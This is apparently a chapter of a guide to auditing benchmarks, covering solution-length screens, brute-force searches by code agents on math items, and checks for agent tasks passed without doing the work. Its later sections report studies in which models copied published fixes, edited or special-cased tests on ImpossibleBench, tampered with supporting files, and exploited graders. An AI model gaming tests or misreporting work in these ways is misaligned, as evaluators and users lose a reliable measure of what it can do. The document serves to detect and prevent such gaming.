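The length of a model's output doesn't depend on how the author writes, but it has its own problems. Son, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RESEARCHMATH-14K*, compared output lengths on their collection of research problems with those on four other sets. Longer problem statements might lead to longer answers, so they took 86 problems from each set and matched the samples by statement length, with a median of 100 tokens in each. The table gives the average number of tokens that two models wrote per problem, including their reasoning.

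| Problem set | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchMath-14K | 21,439 | 27,747 |
| HLE-Verified (a checked version of Humanity's Last Exam) | 32,778 | 22,779 |
| AIME | 7,233 | 6,200 |
| AceMath | 2,026 | 2,468 |
| NuminaMath | 1,292 | 1,615 |

Both models wrote far more on the two hardest sets than on the others, but which of those two drew the longer outputs depended on the model. Output length therefore seems good enough to separate research problems from routine exercises, but not to rank hard sets, let alone single items. It also measures a model's effort rather than the length of a solution. Most of the problems in ResearchMath-14K were still open when Son and colleagues collected them, so many of the long outputs were probably failed attempts.

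A long output could equally come from tedious arithmetic. Guo and colleagues' Code2Math system, which turns existing problems into harder ones, uses a separate agent to guard against this. The agent compares each new problem with the original and scores the change from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the solution is no harder to find than before, and a 2 means the problem is harder only because of tedious or repetitive calculation. The system accepts only problems that score at least 3, which requires that the standard method no longer works.

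A person and GPT-5.2 each scored 145 problems on this scale. They gave the same score to 115 (79.3%) and were within one point of each other on 139. Agreement within one point offers limited reassurance, because one point separates a tedious problem from an acceptable one.

Guo and colleagues also treat higher token use as evidence that the new problems are harder, and suggest that the longest outputs reflect deeper search rather than more arithmetic. Token counts can't distinguish the two, so a reviewer would have to read some of the outputs, or give the model a calculator and see whether its outputs become much shorter.

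### Setting a threshold and reviewing the flagged items

There is very little evidence on how accurate length screens are. SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-rebench and First Proof all set length limits, but none reports how many bad items its limit caught or how many good ones it excluded. Builders therefore have to measure accuracy on their own items.

Suppose a builder has 1,000 items and picks 200 at random. Experts label each one as trivial or sound before they see the reference solution, so its length can't influence them. They label 20 trivial and 180 sound. The builder then tries several length limits on the sample and gets the following results, which are invented for illustration.

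| Flag solutions shorter than | Trivial items flagged (of 20) | Sound items flagged (of 180) | Share of flagged items that are trivial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| 100 words | 12 | 18 | 40% |
| 200 words | 17 | 63 | 21% |

With a cutoff of 100 words, the screen would flag about 150 of the 1,000 items, about 60 trivial and 90 sound. Rejecting them all would discard more sound items than trivial ones. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 25 hours, which is probably worthwhile when each item took an expert days to write. About 40 trivial items would still get through, so the screen can't replace the other checks.

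These estimates are rough because the sample has only 20 trivial items, and catching 12 of them is consistent with a true catch rate from about 39% to 78%. The chosen limit will also tend to look better on the sample used to choose it, so the builder should test it on a second labelled sample. Different subjects probably need different limits, since a geometry proof and a short program aren't comparable in length. Reading items just above and below the limit also helps. Son and colleagues took a similar approach to removing duplicate problems, inspecting borderline pairs at several similarity cutoffs before choosing one.

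When the check flags a short solution, the reviewer should look for a known result that gives the answer at once, then have a code agent attempt the item. For a long solution, the reviewer can ask the author whether the item is several tasks, and whether smaller numbers would remove the tedium without making the answer easier to guess.

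## Using a code agent to search for brute-force solutions

A short reference solution suggests that an item has a shortcut but doesn't prove it. A benchmark builder can test whether brute force works by having a code agent try it. If the agent finds the right answer by search alone, solving that item is weak evidence of mathematical ability, at least for models that can run code.

### The procedure

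1. Tell the agent to find the answer by trying candidates, without first deriving a formula or method.
2. Fix its tools, running time and number of attempts in advance.
3. Run it several times, with a fresh start each time.
4. Run the same model on the item without code.
5. Compare each answer with the key.
6. Read the program behind every correct answer.
7. If search really does solve the item, enlarge the problem, change what it asks, or drop it.

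Without the instruction in step 1, a capable agent will usually mix mathematics and code. On the subset item, it might derive the recurrence and use a program only for the additions, in which case its success would not show whether brute force works. Someone still has to read the programs, because an agent may ignore the instruction.

The limits in step 2 define what counts as brute force. Any finite search succeeds given enough time, so calling an item resistant means little without a stated budget. The budget should at least match what models will have during the benchmark. If they can run code for an hour, a two-minute search is too weak a test. The agent should normally work offline, because otherwise it could search an online table of integer sequences for the first few counts and copy the rest.

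Each item needs several runs because an agent may write a faulty program on one run and a working one on the next. One success in five is enough to send an item for review, since a model taking the benchmark could write the same program. If a search covers every candidate and its answer differs from the key, the key may be wrong, and the item goes back to the audit of answer keys.

Some builders will already have written a slow program to confirm the answer key on small cases. They can run it on the full-size problem before using an agent. If it finishes in time, the item fails the check.

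### Enumeration and extrapolation on the subset item

The original subset item fails this check immediately. The obvious remedy is a larger set.

| Set | Number of subsets | Time at a million checks a second |
|---|---|---|
| {1, ..., 20} | 2²⁰ ≈ 1.05 million | 1 second |
| {1, ..., 40} | 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² | 13 days |
| {1, ..., 60} | 2⁶⁰ ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | 36,500 years |

The last figure overstates the difficulty of brute force because it is based on a very naive search. A better program builds each subset one number at a time and never adds a number next to one it has already chosen, so it visits only subsets that qualify. For {1, ..., 60} there are 4,052,739,537,881 of these. At a million a second, one computer would need about 47 days, and 1,000 computers would need a little over an hour. A builder should therefore choose the size based on the best search they can think of. With {1, ...,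 100}, even the better program would take one computer about 29 million years.

An agent can still extrapolate from small cases at either size. A program finds the first five counts (2, 3, 5, 8 and 13) almost instantly, and an agent that recognises them as Fibonacci numbers can then write a two-line program that gives the count for 60, 100 or a million.

The agent can work out the rule without recognising the sequence. If each term is a fixed combination of the previous d terms, the first 2d terms are normally enough to find the combination. Here d is 2, so the counts 2, 3, 5 and 8 are enough. If the problem banned three consecutive numbers instead of two, the counts would be 2, 4, 7, 13, 24 and 44. Then d would be 3, so these six terms would be enough, and the largest set would have only 64 subsets.

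The builder can only stop extrapolation by changing the problem. The builder could require a proof that the recurrence holds, which would need a different kind of grader, or choose a condition whose small cases follow no simple rule. In the second case, there may be no neat derivation either, and the problem would test little except computation.

### The brute-force check in MathConstruct

Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) ran this check on every problem in their benchmark, *MATHCONSTRUCT*. Each problem asks for a mathematical object with certain properties. One asks for a 10 × 10 matrix with zeros on the main diagonal, positive numbers everywhere else, and a rank of at most 3, which means that at most three of its rows are linearly independent. Many matrices meet these conditions, so a program tests whether the answer does, instead of comparing it with a key.

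Search is a natural approach to such problems because their conditions are easy to test. A program can generate candidates, test each one and stop at the first that works. Unlike a program that counts subsets, it doesn't have to cover every possibility.

The team read about 3,500 problems from 20 mathematics competitions and selected 158. People reviewed each one, and three automated checks followed. The first tested the formatting instructions and the grader by requiring a language model to solve the problem when given its solution. The second sent solutions longer than 4,000 characters to a reviewer, so that models wouldn't fail just because they had to write so much. In the third, a code agent flagged problems it could solve by brute force.

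The team repaired most of the faulty problems by revising the statement or the numbers in it, and dropped the 37 they couldn't repair, which left 121. They don't say how many of the 37 failed each check, so readers can't tell how much the brute-force search contributed. The checks missed some faults, and by September 2025 the team had dropped five more problems and corrected the grader for another five.

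The brute-force prompt tells the model to reason about whether its approach is a valid brute-force search before writing one program without optimisations. The program runs for at most two minutes on a single processor core, with 1 GB of memory and no internet access. The model receives the output and can put the answer in the required format, but it can't revise the program. Balunović and colleagues ruled out a second attempt so that the model couldn't switch to a cleverer method.

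They also tested a second agent, which they encouraged to solve small cases by brute force and then generalise. This agent could revise its program after seeing the output. The table shows how both agents performed on the final set of problems, compared with the same models working without code.

| Setting | GPT-4o, average | GPT-4o, robust | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, robust |
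|---|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 3.9% | 0.8% | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| Brute force only | 7.0% | 1.7% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
| Small cases, then generalise | 11.9% | 4.1% | 18.2% | 5.8% |

The average and robust scores differ because the 121 problems come in 455 variations, made by changing numbers such as the size of the grid. Average accuracy is the share of a problem's variations that a model solves, averaged over all problems. For robust accuracy, a problem counts only if the model solves all its variations. By that measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved three problems by brute force and seven by generalising.

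Robust accuracy gives some protection against brute-force search, because a program that finishes on a small variation may run out of time on a larger one. In a separate test on ten problems with 24 variations each, the brute-force agent succeeded only on very small variations. Some of these were trivial. For instance, any 2 × 2 grid has a rank of at most 2, so the rank condition in the earlier example excludes nothing at that size. The builders generally left such variations out of the benchmark.

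Search explains only part of the drop from average to robust accuracy, though, because a stricter scoring rule lowers any imperfect solver's score. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model in the original tests, fell from 60.5% to 41.3% without using any code.

The team reviewed the brute-force agent's correct answers and judged that most involved real reasoning or came from luck. They also kept the problems that the second agent solved, because they considered finding a pattern in small cases to be meaningful reasoning. Whether an answer found this way should count as cheating depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Keeping such problems is reasonable for MathConstruct, since an object built from a wrong pattern will usually fail the grader's tests, but it suits the subset item less well if the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can derive the count.

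### Running the same model without code

A code agent may answer a problem correctly without needing the code, because the model may remember the problem from its training data or be able to solve it by reasoning alone. In MathConstruct, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 5.0% without code and 9.9% with brute force. So the model may have been able to solve up to about half of the brute-force agent's solved problems without code, although the two runs didn't necessarily solve the same problems.

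*Backtrader-Bench* (Zhao and Raissi, 2026) filters its questions automatically with two runs, one without tools and one with them. The questions are about backtesting, which means simulating a trading strategy on past prices. The filter is meant to keep questions that a model can answer only by running code, whereas a builder who wants to exclude brute force has the opposite aim. One model wrote multiple-choice questions, each with a program that computed the answer. GPT-5.4 then tried each question without tools, and the system discarded those it answered correctly. A solver with tools tried the rest, and the system kept those it answered correctly. Questions that both solvers got wrong would have gone to a person. Of 98 well-formed questions, the system discarded 60 and kept 38, so none needed human review.

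The label "needs code" depended heavily on the model. When Zhao and Raissi gave the 38 questions to other models without tools, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 60.5% correctly, far above the 25% expected from guessing. Some of these questions may have passed the filter only because GPT-5.4 was unlucky on its single attempt. Lucky guesses could also make the filter discard about a quarter of the questions that do need code. Repeating the run without code would reduce both errors.

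For a benchmark meant to test reasoning, the two runs can be read together like this.

| Told to search, with code | Without code | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | The code made the difference; read the program to see whether it searched or generalised |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The item is easy for this model, or the model remembers the answer; a weaker model might still need the search |
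| Fails | Succeeds | Reasoning solves the item and search may not, which is what the builder wants |
| Fails | Fails | The agent found no brute-force solution within its budget |

The last two readings hold only if the agent wrote a sound search program, which it often may not have done.

### Reading the programs that succeed

It is often hard to tell whether a program solved a problem by search or by mathematics, as two examples from MathConstruct show. The first problem asks for 27 different numbers in a circle, such that any three neighbours are evenly spaced once sorted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's program built the circle one number at a time. Only three values can follow any two neighbours, so the program had far fewer possibilities to consider than if it had tried arbitrary numbers. Even so, there are up to 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, ways to continue from one starting pair. The program finished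 within two minutes, so it probably reached a solution early by chance.

In the second example, the task was to find a whole number n with exactly 60 divisors between √n and 2√n. GPT-4o, working as the agent that could generalise, first wrote a program that tried to test every number up to a million, but it ran out of time. Because n must have many divisors, its second program tried only products of powers of the six smallest primes. That left 4,096 candidates, and the program returned 6,985,199,471,250. The first program could not have succeeded, because this number is about seven million times its upper limit.

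Both programs narrowed the search, and a reviewer can ask where each restriction came from. In the first example, the restriction follows almost directly from the definition of evenly spaced numbers, so the program is close to pure brute force. In the second, the model had to work out what kind of number to look for before the program could search for it, and working that out is part of the ability the problem tests.

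Timing the program on smaller versions of the item can help the reviewer tell whether it enumerates subsets or uses the recurrence. A program that enumerates subsets should take about twice as long for each number added to the set, whereas one that uses the recurrence will hardly slow down. This works less well for a program that stops at the first solution, because its running time depends partly on luck.

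### A limit on computation in SqueezeBench

*SqueezeBench* (Manrique, Xia and Szeider, 2026) bases an automatic rule on running time. The benchmark has ten open problems in combinatorics, each about a quantity f(n) whose exact value mathematicians know only for small n. One such quantity is the length of the shortest Golomb ruler with n marks. A Golomb ruler is one on which no two pairs of marks are the same distance apart. The shortest with three marks has length 3, with marks at 0, 1 and 3.

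Participants submit an upper or lower bound on f(n), with a proof in the language Lean. The new bound must be at least as good as the current record for every n and better for at least one. Because f(n) is a valid bound on itself, someone could submit a program that computes it by exhaustive search. The program would contain no new mathematics, but nobody could improve on its bound.

To close the loophole, the system evaluates each submitted function at every n up to 100, with a fixed limit on computation for each value. No known algorithm can compute f(n) within that limit when n is close to 100, so a function that relies on exhaustive search fails. A separate limit on the proofs keeps participants from replacing an argument with a huge search. The system measures computation in Lean's own units of work instead of seconds, so the result doesn't depend on the computer. Benchmark builders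 who use code agents could similarly count the candidates a program tests.

A function could still use a formula up to 100 and search beyond it, so a maintainer checks each submitter's report for this. The rule can also reject functions that do no searching. In the trial runs, it rejected one record, a legitimate bound whose first version took too long to compute for every n from 59 to 100. The submitting agent then wrote a faster version, which passed. Manrique and colleagues don't report catching an exhaustive search, so the support for the rule is the argument about known algorithms.

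Golomb rulers also show that a large number of candidates doesn't make exhaustive search impossible. There are about 10⁴⁵ ways to place 28 marks on a ruler of length 585. Yet distributed.net, a project that pools volunteers' computers, used exhaustive search to confirm that 585 is the shortest possible length for a 28-mark Golomb ruler. It can't have tested that many rulers one by one, so its programs must have ruled out nearly all of them in large groups.

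### Changing an item that search can solve

The easiest fix is usually to enlarge the problem. Adding ten numbers to the subset item multiplies the work of simple enumeration by 1,024 but leaves the derivation unchanged. However, a very large problem may test something else. In MathConstruct, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved nearly all the trivial variations but did worse as the problems grew, because it had to write long answers and calculate with large numbers. The builder should therefore stop enlarging the problem once search is clearly infeasible.

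If a larger version doesn't help, the builder can change the question. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) contains 12 pairs of problems in which one small change removes an efficient method. In one pair, the solver has to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. With two colours, the colour of one point determines the colours of its neighbours, so a program can follow the links. With three colours, there is a choice at each step and the problem becomes NP-complete, so no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

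An item with that label may still be solvable by brute force, because the label describes how the difficulty grows, and small cases can be easy. A network of 20 points has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, three-colourings. A program that checks a million a second could go through them all in under an hour. The benchmark's largest colouring problems have around 1,200 points.

Sayeedi and colleagues also describe a way to decide what kind of change a problem needs. A language model rewrites each problem to make it harder for a panel of four other models that write code. After each round, another model summarises the shortcut that the successful models used. It labels the shortcut "mutable" if new wording could remove it, or a "structural floor" if the shortcut is the task itself. If the shortcut is mutable, the system rewrites the text again. Once a shortcut is labelled a structural floor, the system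 instead looks for test inputs on which the successful programs give wrong answers.

Rewording the subset item as a story about guests who won't sit next to each other might hide its link to the Fibonacci numbers from a model that only remembers the textbook version. Enumeration and extrapolation from small cases would still work after any rewording, so the builder would have to change the mathematics or drop the item to prevent them.

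Any rewrite can break a problem, and a broken problem looks very resistant to brute force, so every rewrite in the paired study must pass a set of validity checks. The reference solver must reproduce the answer to each example in the new text, automatic scans must confirm that the input format and numerical limits haven't changed, and a model from outside the panel must solve the problem. Another model scores the text for clarity and faithfulness to the original, but a high score can't make up for failing any of the other checks.

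Some bad rewrites still got through. Three people compared 480 rewrites with the originals and judged that 20 (4.2%) had changed the task or introduced an error. The team removed those 20, but if the unsampled rewrites had the same error rate, about 70 bad ones remain among the benchmark's 2,114 problems. Builders should therefore repeat the solution-given test and the answer-key check after changing a problem to resist brute force.

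### What a failed search shows

A search can fail because the program times out, crashes or returns a wrong answer. Only a time-out is evidence that the item resists brute force, and only if the program was correct. In the paired study, crashes caused 44.1% of the failed test cases on the NP-complete problems, wrong answers 33.2%, and time-outs only 22.7%. Nearly half of the crashes across the benchmark came from malformed or truncated code. Raising the time limit from one second to ten increased the average success rate only from 28.5% to 31.9%. The study's prompt asked for efficient solutions, so these figures don't directly measure how well models write brute-force programs.

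In *MAS-Algorithm*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked five Qwen3 models to write brute-force programs for a set of competitive programming problems, and counted a program as acceptable if it passed or ran out of time.

| Model | Acceptable brute-force programs | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 39.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 61.1% | 38.9% |
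| Qwen3-235B | 71.1% | 28.9% |

The true failure rates could be higher, because some programs that ran out of time may also have been wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have more trouble with correctness than with speed, and that checks based on brute-force programs the models write are not yet reliable. These open-weight models are well behind the current frontier, so the best current agents would probably fail much less often.

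Even the lowest of these failure rates, 29%, would matter. If 100 items in a benchmark can be solved by brute force, an agent run once on each would fail to write a working program for about 29 of them, and the check would wrongly clear those items. Running the agent three times on each item would reduce the expected number to about 2.4 (100 × 0.29³) if the runs are independent. The reduction would be smaller if the runs tend to make the same mistakes.

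A builder can reduce this error by testing the program separately from the item. In *Solvita* (2026), a system for solving programming problems, a prompt tells the model to revise its brute-force program if it doesn't reproduce the sample outputs published with a problem. For the subset item, the builder could run the program on sets of one to four numbers and check that it returns 2, 3, 5 and 8. If it does and then runs out of time on {1, ..., 60}, that is evidence that this kind of search can't solve the item within the time limit. The builder should hide those four counts from the agent, because it could infer the recurrence from them.

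It also helps to mix in some items known to be solvable by brute force, such as the original version with 20 numbers. If the agent solves 45 out of 50 of these, it misses about 10% of items of that kind. It could miss a larger share of items that are harder to turn into a program.

Even if a correct program runs out of time, this shows only that this agent found no brute-force solution within this budget. Faster hardware is fairly easy to allow for, because 1,000 times more computing power lets simple enumeration handle only about ten more numbers. Better methods are a bigger threat. On the 60-number version, one simple improvement cut the search from 36,500 years to 47 days, and extrapolation reduced it to almost no time. Stronger models are more likely to find such improvements.

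The published MathConstruct search results come from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now very old. By September 2025, GPT-5 averaged 82.0% on the benchmark, compared with 60.5% for the best model in the original tests. A builder should record the model, prompt, budget and date with each result, and repeat the search when a much stronger model appears, starting with the items where the earlier search came closest to finishing.

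## Checking agent tasks for passes earned without doing the work

On the subset item, a code agent has only the problem statement and whatever it can compute. In an agent task, it also has an environment, such as a software project, a set of websites or a customer database, and the grader inspects what the agent leaves behind. This adds ways to pass that don't involve search. The answer may be on the internet, in the project's history or in a file that the builder forgot to delete. The tests may cover only part of the job, or the grader may pass an agent that changes nothing. If the grader runs on the agent's own machine, the agent may also be able to alter what the grader reads.

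Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), divide passes earned without doing the work into two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that gives the solution away. In grader gaming, the agent's work satisfies the scoring program without accomplishing the task. An agent can do either without breaking a stated rule. According to NIST's *Background* to the same work, a pass earned in a way the evaluator did not intend undermines the measurement, regardless of what the model understood.

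A builder can run four checks for such passes.

| Check | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that does nothing | It passes any task | Tests that accept half-finished work |
| An agent that returns every possible answer | It passes any task | Faults in tasks that don't ask for an answer in words |
| A run with the internet and project history closed | The score drops | Solutions that the model memorised in training |
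| A deliberately impossible version of the task | Any agent passes | Copied solutions, which fail the altered tests too |

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues built their Agentic Benchmark Checklist from a study of 17 widely used agent benchmarks, earlier reports of faults, and their own experience. Its first two parts cover task validity and outcome validity, the two conditions introduced at the start. They include checks of whether the environment is clean before each task, whether the agent can access the correct answers, and whether an automatic solver can complete the task. The third part covers whether the benchmark's builders report the faults they couldn't remove.

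The checklist gives a benchmark one point for each item it satisfies. Of the ten benchmarks it was applied to, seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. In experiments, the effects of these faults varied widely. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any job, because the builders hadn't fully separated the agent from the tests. On KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics chips, the tests varied the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout, which overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

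Builders can also use the checklist to revise their own benchmarks. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. For one type of attack, its grader looked for a sign that the agent had attempted the attack without checking that it had worked. For another, agents passed consistently in trial runs, which led the team to discover a way to pass that they hadn't intended. Using the checklist to fix the benchmark reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

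### Agents that do nothing or answer everything

Of the four checks, the do-nothing agent takes the least effort to run, and it produced the checklist's best-known result. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from customers of an airline or a shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to refuse. The grader checks that the customer database hasn't changed, so an agent that returns an empty reply also passes. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The do-nothing agent passed only 6% of the shop tasks.

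The 35% is therefore hard to interpret. It could come mostly from requests the agent handled properly, or mostly from impossible ones it left alone for any reason. Removing the impossible requests would fix the score but lose a useful test, since a good agent should know when to refuse. A better remedy is to require evidence of the refusal, such as a correct explanation of the rule that prevents the change.

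The second agent tests whether the grader penalises wrong answers that accompany the right one. For the subset item, it would list every whole number up to 100,000, and a grader that searched the reply for 17,711 would pass it. On τ-bench, 2% of the airline tasks accepted any reply that contained a certain piece of text from the database. An agent that returned the whole database would pass those tasks and the impossible requests, which together make up 40% of the airline tasks. WebArena's text matching ignored irrelevant additions, and its model judge accepted an empty reply on tasks with no answer. Together, these faults inflated agents' scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

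Neither agent can detect thin tests, which reject an empty submission but accept an incomplete one. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming task that asked for a new cache, a store for recently used data. The tests covered only what happened when something went wrong, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed. The team discarded 33 of the benchmark's 731 tasks because their tests were inadequate. A builder can find such tasks by removing part of the reference solution and checking whether the grader rejects what is left.

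### Finding the fix online or in the project's history

The tasks in SWE-bench and its successors come from public software, so the developers' fix is usually still online, where an agent with internet access can look it up. The copy of the project that the agent receives may also include later changes.

CAISI used AI reviewers to search its old evaluation records for passes earned without doing the work, and people confirmed every successful case. On Cybench, a collection of past hacking-contest challenges, CAISI found that GPT-5 had solved challenges in three runs by finding published solutions or answers, and o3 had done so in one. These four runs made up 0.3% of the records. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 had read a later version of the code in two successful runs. In five others, o4-mini had passed the tests with changes that clearly wouldn't fix the problem in real use.

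Hamin and Edelman report SWE-bench Verified rates of 0.1% and 0.2%. These are averages over five models, each of which attempted 498 tasks once, so they hide differences between models. All five bad fixes came from o4-mini, which makes its own rate 1%. The rates are also lower bounds, because the AI reviewers may have missed some cases. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. For example, every model guessed an answer on at least one Cybench task, but no guess was right.

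A later audit found far more copying with a newer model. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, used an AI agent to review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the model retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs. It found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the project's history in 9%. Cursor then repeated the evaluation with the history removed and internet access blocked, except to services that supply software packages.

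| Model | SWE-bench Pro, open | SWE-bench Pro, closed | Drop on Pro | Drop on SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points | 9.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own) | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points | 7.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | Under 1 point | Under 1 point |

Cursor's Composer model competes with Claude, so Cursor has an interest in how Claude's scores look. But Composer's score fell more than Claude's on SWE-bench Pro, which makes it less likely that the audit was designed to favour Composer. Cursor also promotes its private benchmark, CursorBench, as less vulnerable to this problem, so it benefits from doubts about public benchmarks.

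If 63% of the successes used a retrieved fix, they accounted for about 55 of the 87.1 points. Closing access lowered the score by only 14.1 points, so the model could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix. Dan and colleagues, who built the benchmark, report a similar pattern. A frontier model had copied the published solution on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of them (68%) with GitHub, the main site for public code, blocked.

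Scores also vary between runs for other reasons, and the number of failures that become passes gives a rough idea of how much. In SWE-Bench Pro Verified, another repair of the benchmark, blocking access turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce such a difference.

The score drop in a closed run can still be an inaccurate measure of the effect of copying. The drop is too large if the run also blocks documentation that a programmer would legitimately use, and too small if a package service offers a later version of the same software with the fix included. The amount of copying also depends on the instructions. Jain found that attempts became more frequent when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping. When Dan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on their repaired benchmark with the internet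 open, only 32 of 642 runs contacted a code-hosting site.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the centre now runs coding evaluations fully offline. Its cybersecurity evaluations still allow package installation and access to a list of approved sites, because agents often had good reasons to use them. CAISI also rewrote unclear rules, such as one that banned looking up any further information about a weakness, even though CAISI considered it reasonable to download and inspect the software's source code.

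### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

Blocking internet access doesn't help if the model learned the fix in training. Such exposure in training was one of two reasons OpenAI gave for abandoning SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks it had released in August 2024 after software engineers screened them for faults. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

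OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced a particular implementation that the task description didn't require. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and a further 5.1% had other faults.

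OpenAI calls about 82 of the tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, extremely difficult or impossible. If an honest solver could pass none of them, the highest possible honest score would be about 84%, only three points above the best result at the time. The true limit could be higher, since some of these tasks may be solvable, or lower, since OpenAI didn't audit 362 of the benchmark's tasks.

OpenAI's second reason was memorisation. It had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about the tasks, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. The two problems reinforce each other, because when a test requires a function name that appears nowhere in the description, a model that has memorised the published fix has a large advantage over one that reasons from the description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered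 almost impossible. On one of these, its reasoning included details from the software's release notes about a setting that the tests required.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) dates the withdrawal to July 2026. Some tasks had tests that checked too little. Engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, and OpenAI's AI-assisted review chose it in 4.1%.

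### Making a task deliberately impossible

The 31 nearly impossible tasks were useful evidence because an honest solver should have failed them. A builder can create such tasks on purpose. Suppose an agent has to write a program that counts the subsets for any set size, and one test expects 17,711 for {1, ..., 20}. The builder changes that test to expect 17,710 and leaves the task description unchanged. Now only a program that departs from the description can pass. This recreates the wrong answer key from earlier sections, so the altered task must stay out of the benchmark's normal score.

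*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) did this with tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems. It changed the tests in two ways. The one-off version alters the expected result of one test, as in the subset example. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds a second that contradicts it, so passing both would require the result to be both 17,711 and 17,710.

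Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes to the tests, and some of them didn't make the task impossible. To catch these on SWE-bench, the team ran the original fix and an empty submission against the altered tests, which both should fail. They removed the 8.8% of one-off versions and 3.4% of conflicting versions where either submission passed. They couldn't run this check on LiveCodeBench because it lacks standard solutions.

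The agents could read and edit the tests and had up to ten submissions, with feedback after each failure. Their instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Even so, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench versions and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench versions. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that treated the tested cases specially.

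These rates depended heavily on the agents' instructions, whether they could see the tests, and whether they could decline a task. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench versions, changing from loose to strict instructions lowered GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still passed 33% under the strict ones. Hiding the tests lowered the rates to nearly zero on SWE-bench, though it also made the agents worse at the original tasks. Letting GPT-5 stop and report a faulty task lowered its rate on the conflicting SWE-bench versions from 54% to 9%, but the same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

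A builder needs to run impossible versions of the tasks under the same conditions as the real benchmark, with the models it will test, because the published rates come from 2025 models and don't predict how newer ones will behave. Those rates also don't give the share of false passes on ordinary tasks, because a model can often solve those properly. Suppose a model can properly solve 80% of the tasks and takes a successful shortcut on 54% of the rest. It would score 90.8%, of which 10.8 points would be false passes. An equally capable model that took no shortcuts would score 80%.

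### Repairing a task without making it impossible

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, an automatic auditor that looks for flaws that let agents pass without doing the work, before models are tested on a benchmark. It reads the benchmark's code, lists possible flaws, and tries to demonstrate them by getting the highest score it can without doing the tasks. On ten popular agent benchmarks, it found 219 flaws, and on nine of them it reached a nearly perfect score without solving a single task. This shows what an agent trying to cheat could do with knowledge of the grader. It doesn't mean that published scores on those benchmarks are fake, and the successful cases of cheating that CAISI found in real runs were rare.

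A coding agent then repaired the benchmarks. The repairs stopped nearly all the original demonstrations, but BenchJack found new ways to pass when it audited the repaired versions. One round of repairs reduced the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half in only four cases. Benchmarks that ran the agent and the grader in the same place were particularly hard to fix. On four better-designed benchmarks, up to three rounds reduced the share to below 10%. The share fell to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, though a stronger auditor might still find flaws.

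Dan and colleagues dealt with the shared environment by copying the agent's changes into a fresh version of the project and grading them there. Blocking internet access had not been enough, because some agents that couldn't download a fix tampered with supporting files outside their submitted changes.

A repair can also block legitimate solutions, so the builder has to repeat the reference run and the do-nothing check after each repair. In the final version of SWE-bench Pro V2, the reference solution passes all 642 tasks and an empty submission fails all of them.

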